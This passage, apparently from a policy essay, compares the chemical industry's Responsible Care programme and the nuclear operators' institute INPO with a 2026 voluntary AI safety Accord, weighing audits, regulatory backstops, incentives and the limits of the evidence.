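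In 2005, the association began requiring members to hire outside certifiers. According to a conference draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), members' emissions remained higher than those of other plants after this change, and the rate at which they fell did not change relative to non-members. The draft offers these findings as cautions against a more favourable reading of its results. Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo third-party audits, by the association's own count (American Chemistry Council, *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers*, 2025). The experience after 2005 is a warning for the Accord, which also relies on outside auditors without specifying what happens after a bad report.

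### The nuclear operators' institute

American electric utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO has no legal authority over its members, but it inspects their plants and uses pressure from other utilities to get problems fixed. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reported that INPO was inspecting plants about every 17 months.

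INPO's members have reasons to act on its assessments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses every plant and can fine its owner. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote the scholar Joseph Rees, who called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO also sends its reports to an insurer that the utilities sponsor. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a plant's rating affects its insurance premiums and coverage, among other things.

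Good performance also saves utilities money. An INPO executive said that even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Utilities also know that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill likewise thought the oil industry's reputation would "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*).

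| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 firms | All nuclear utilities, once counted at 26 | 6 companies |
| Who checks | Each firm assesses itself | INPO's inspectors, alongside a federal regulator | An auditor that each company chooses |
| Penalty in the background | Expulsion, never used | Fines, shutdown or dearer insurance | None in the text, some under other laws |
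| Private benefit | High for accidents, low for pollution | High | High for some promises, low for delays |
| Result | Probably fewer accidents, no better on pollution | No accident since 1979 on the scale of Three Mile Island | Too early to say |

The evidence that INPO works is weaker than its reputation suggests. Every nuclear utility belongs to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the NRC may deserve much of the credit. Greenpeace objects that INPO is not transparent to the public and failed to prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 2002. INPO's officials told GAO that utilities would be less candid if the reports were public. But GAO also found about twelve cases in two years in which the NRC did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

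AI developers resemble the nuclear utilities in number and in the damage that one member could do to the rest, but they compete more fiercely. Regulation limited competition between utilities, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers. An AI developer that explains exactly how it fixed a dangerous model may help a rival build a better one.

INPO is now having trouble with newcomers that look more like AI companies. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors has joined INPO's supplier scheme. Several of the others have not ruled out joining, but Scott Morris, a former NRC official, says that such firms question anything that does not contribute directly to their profits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC steps back, it will remove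 one of the reasons the voluntary system worked.
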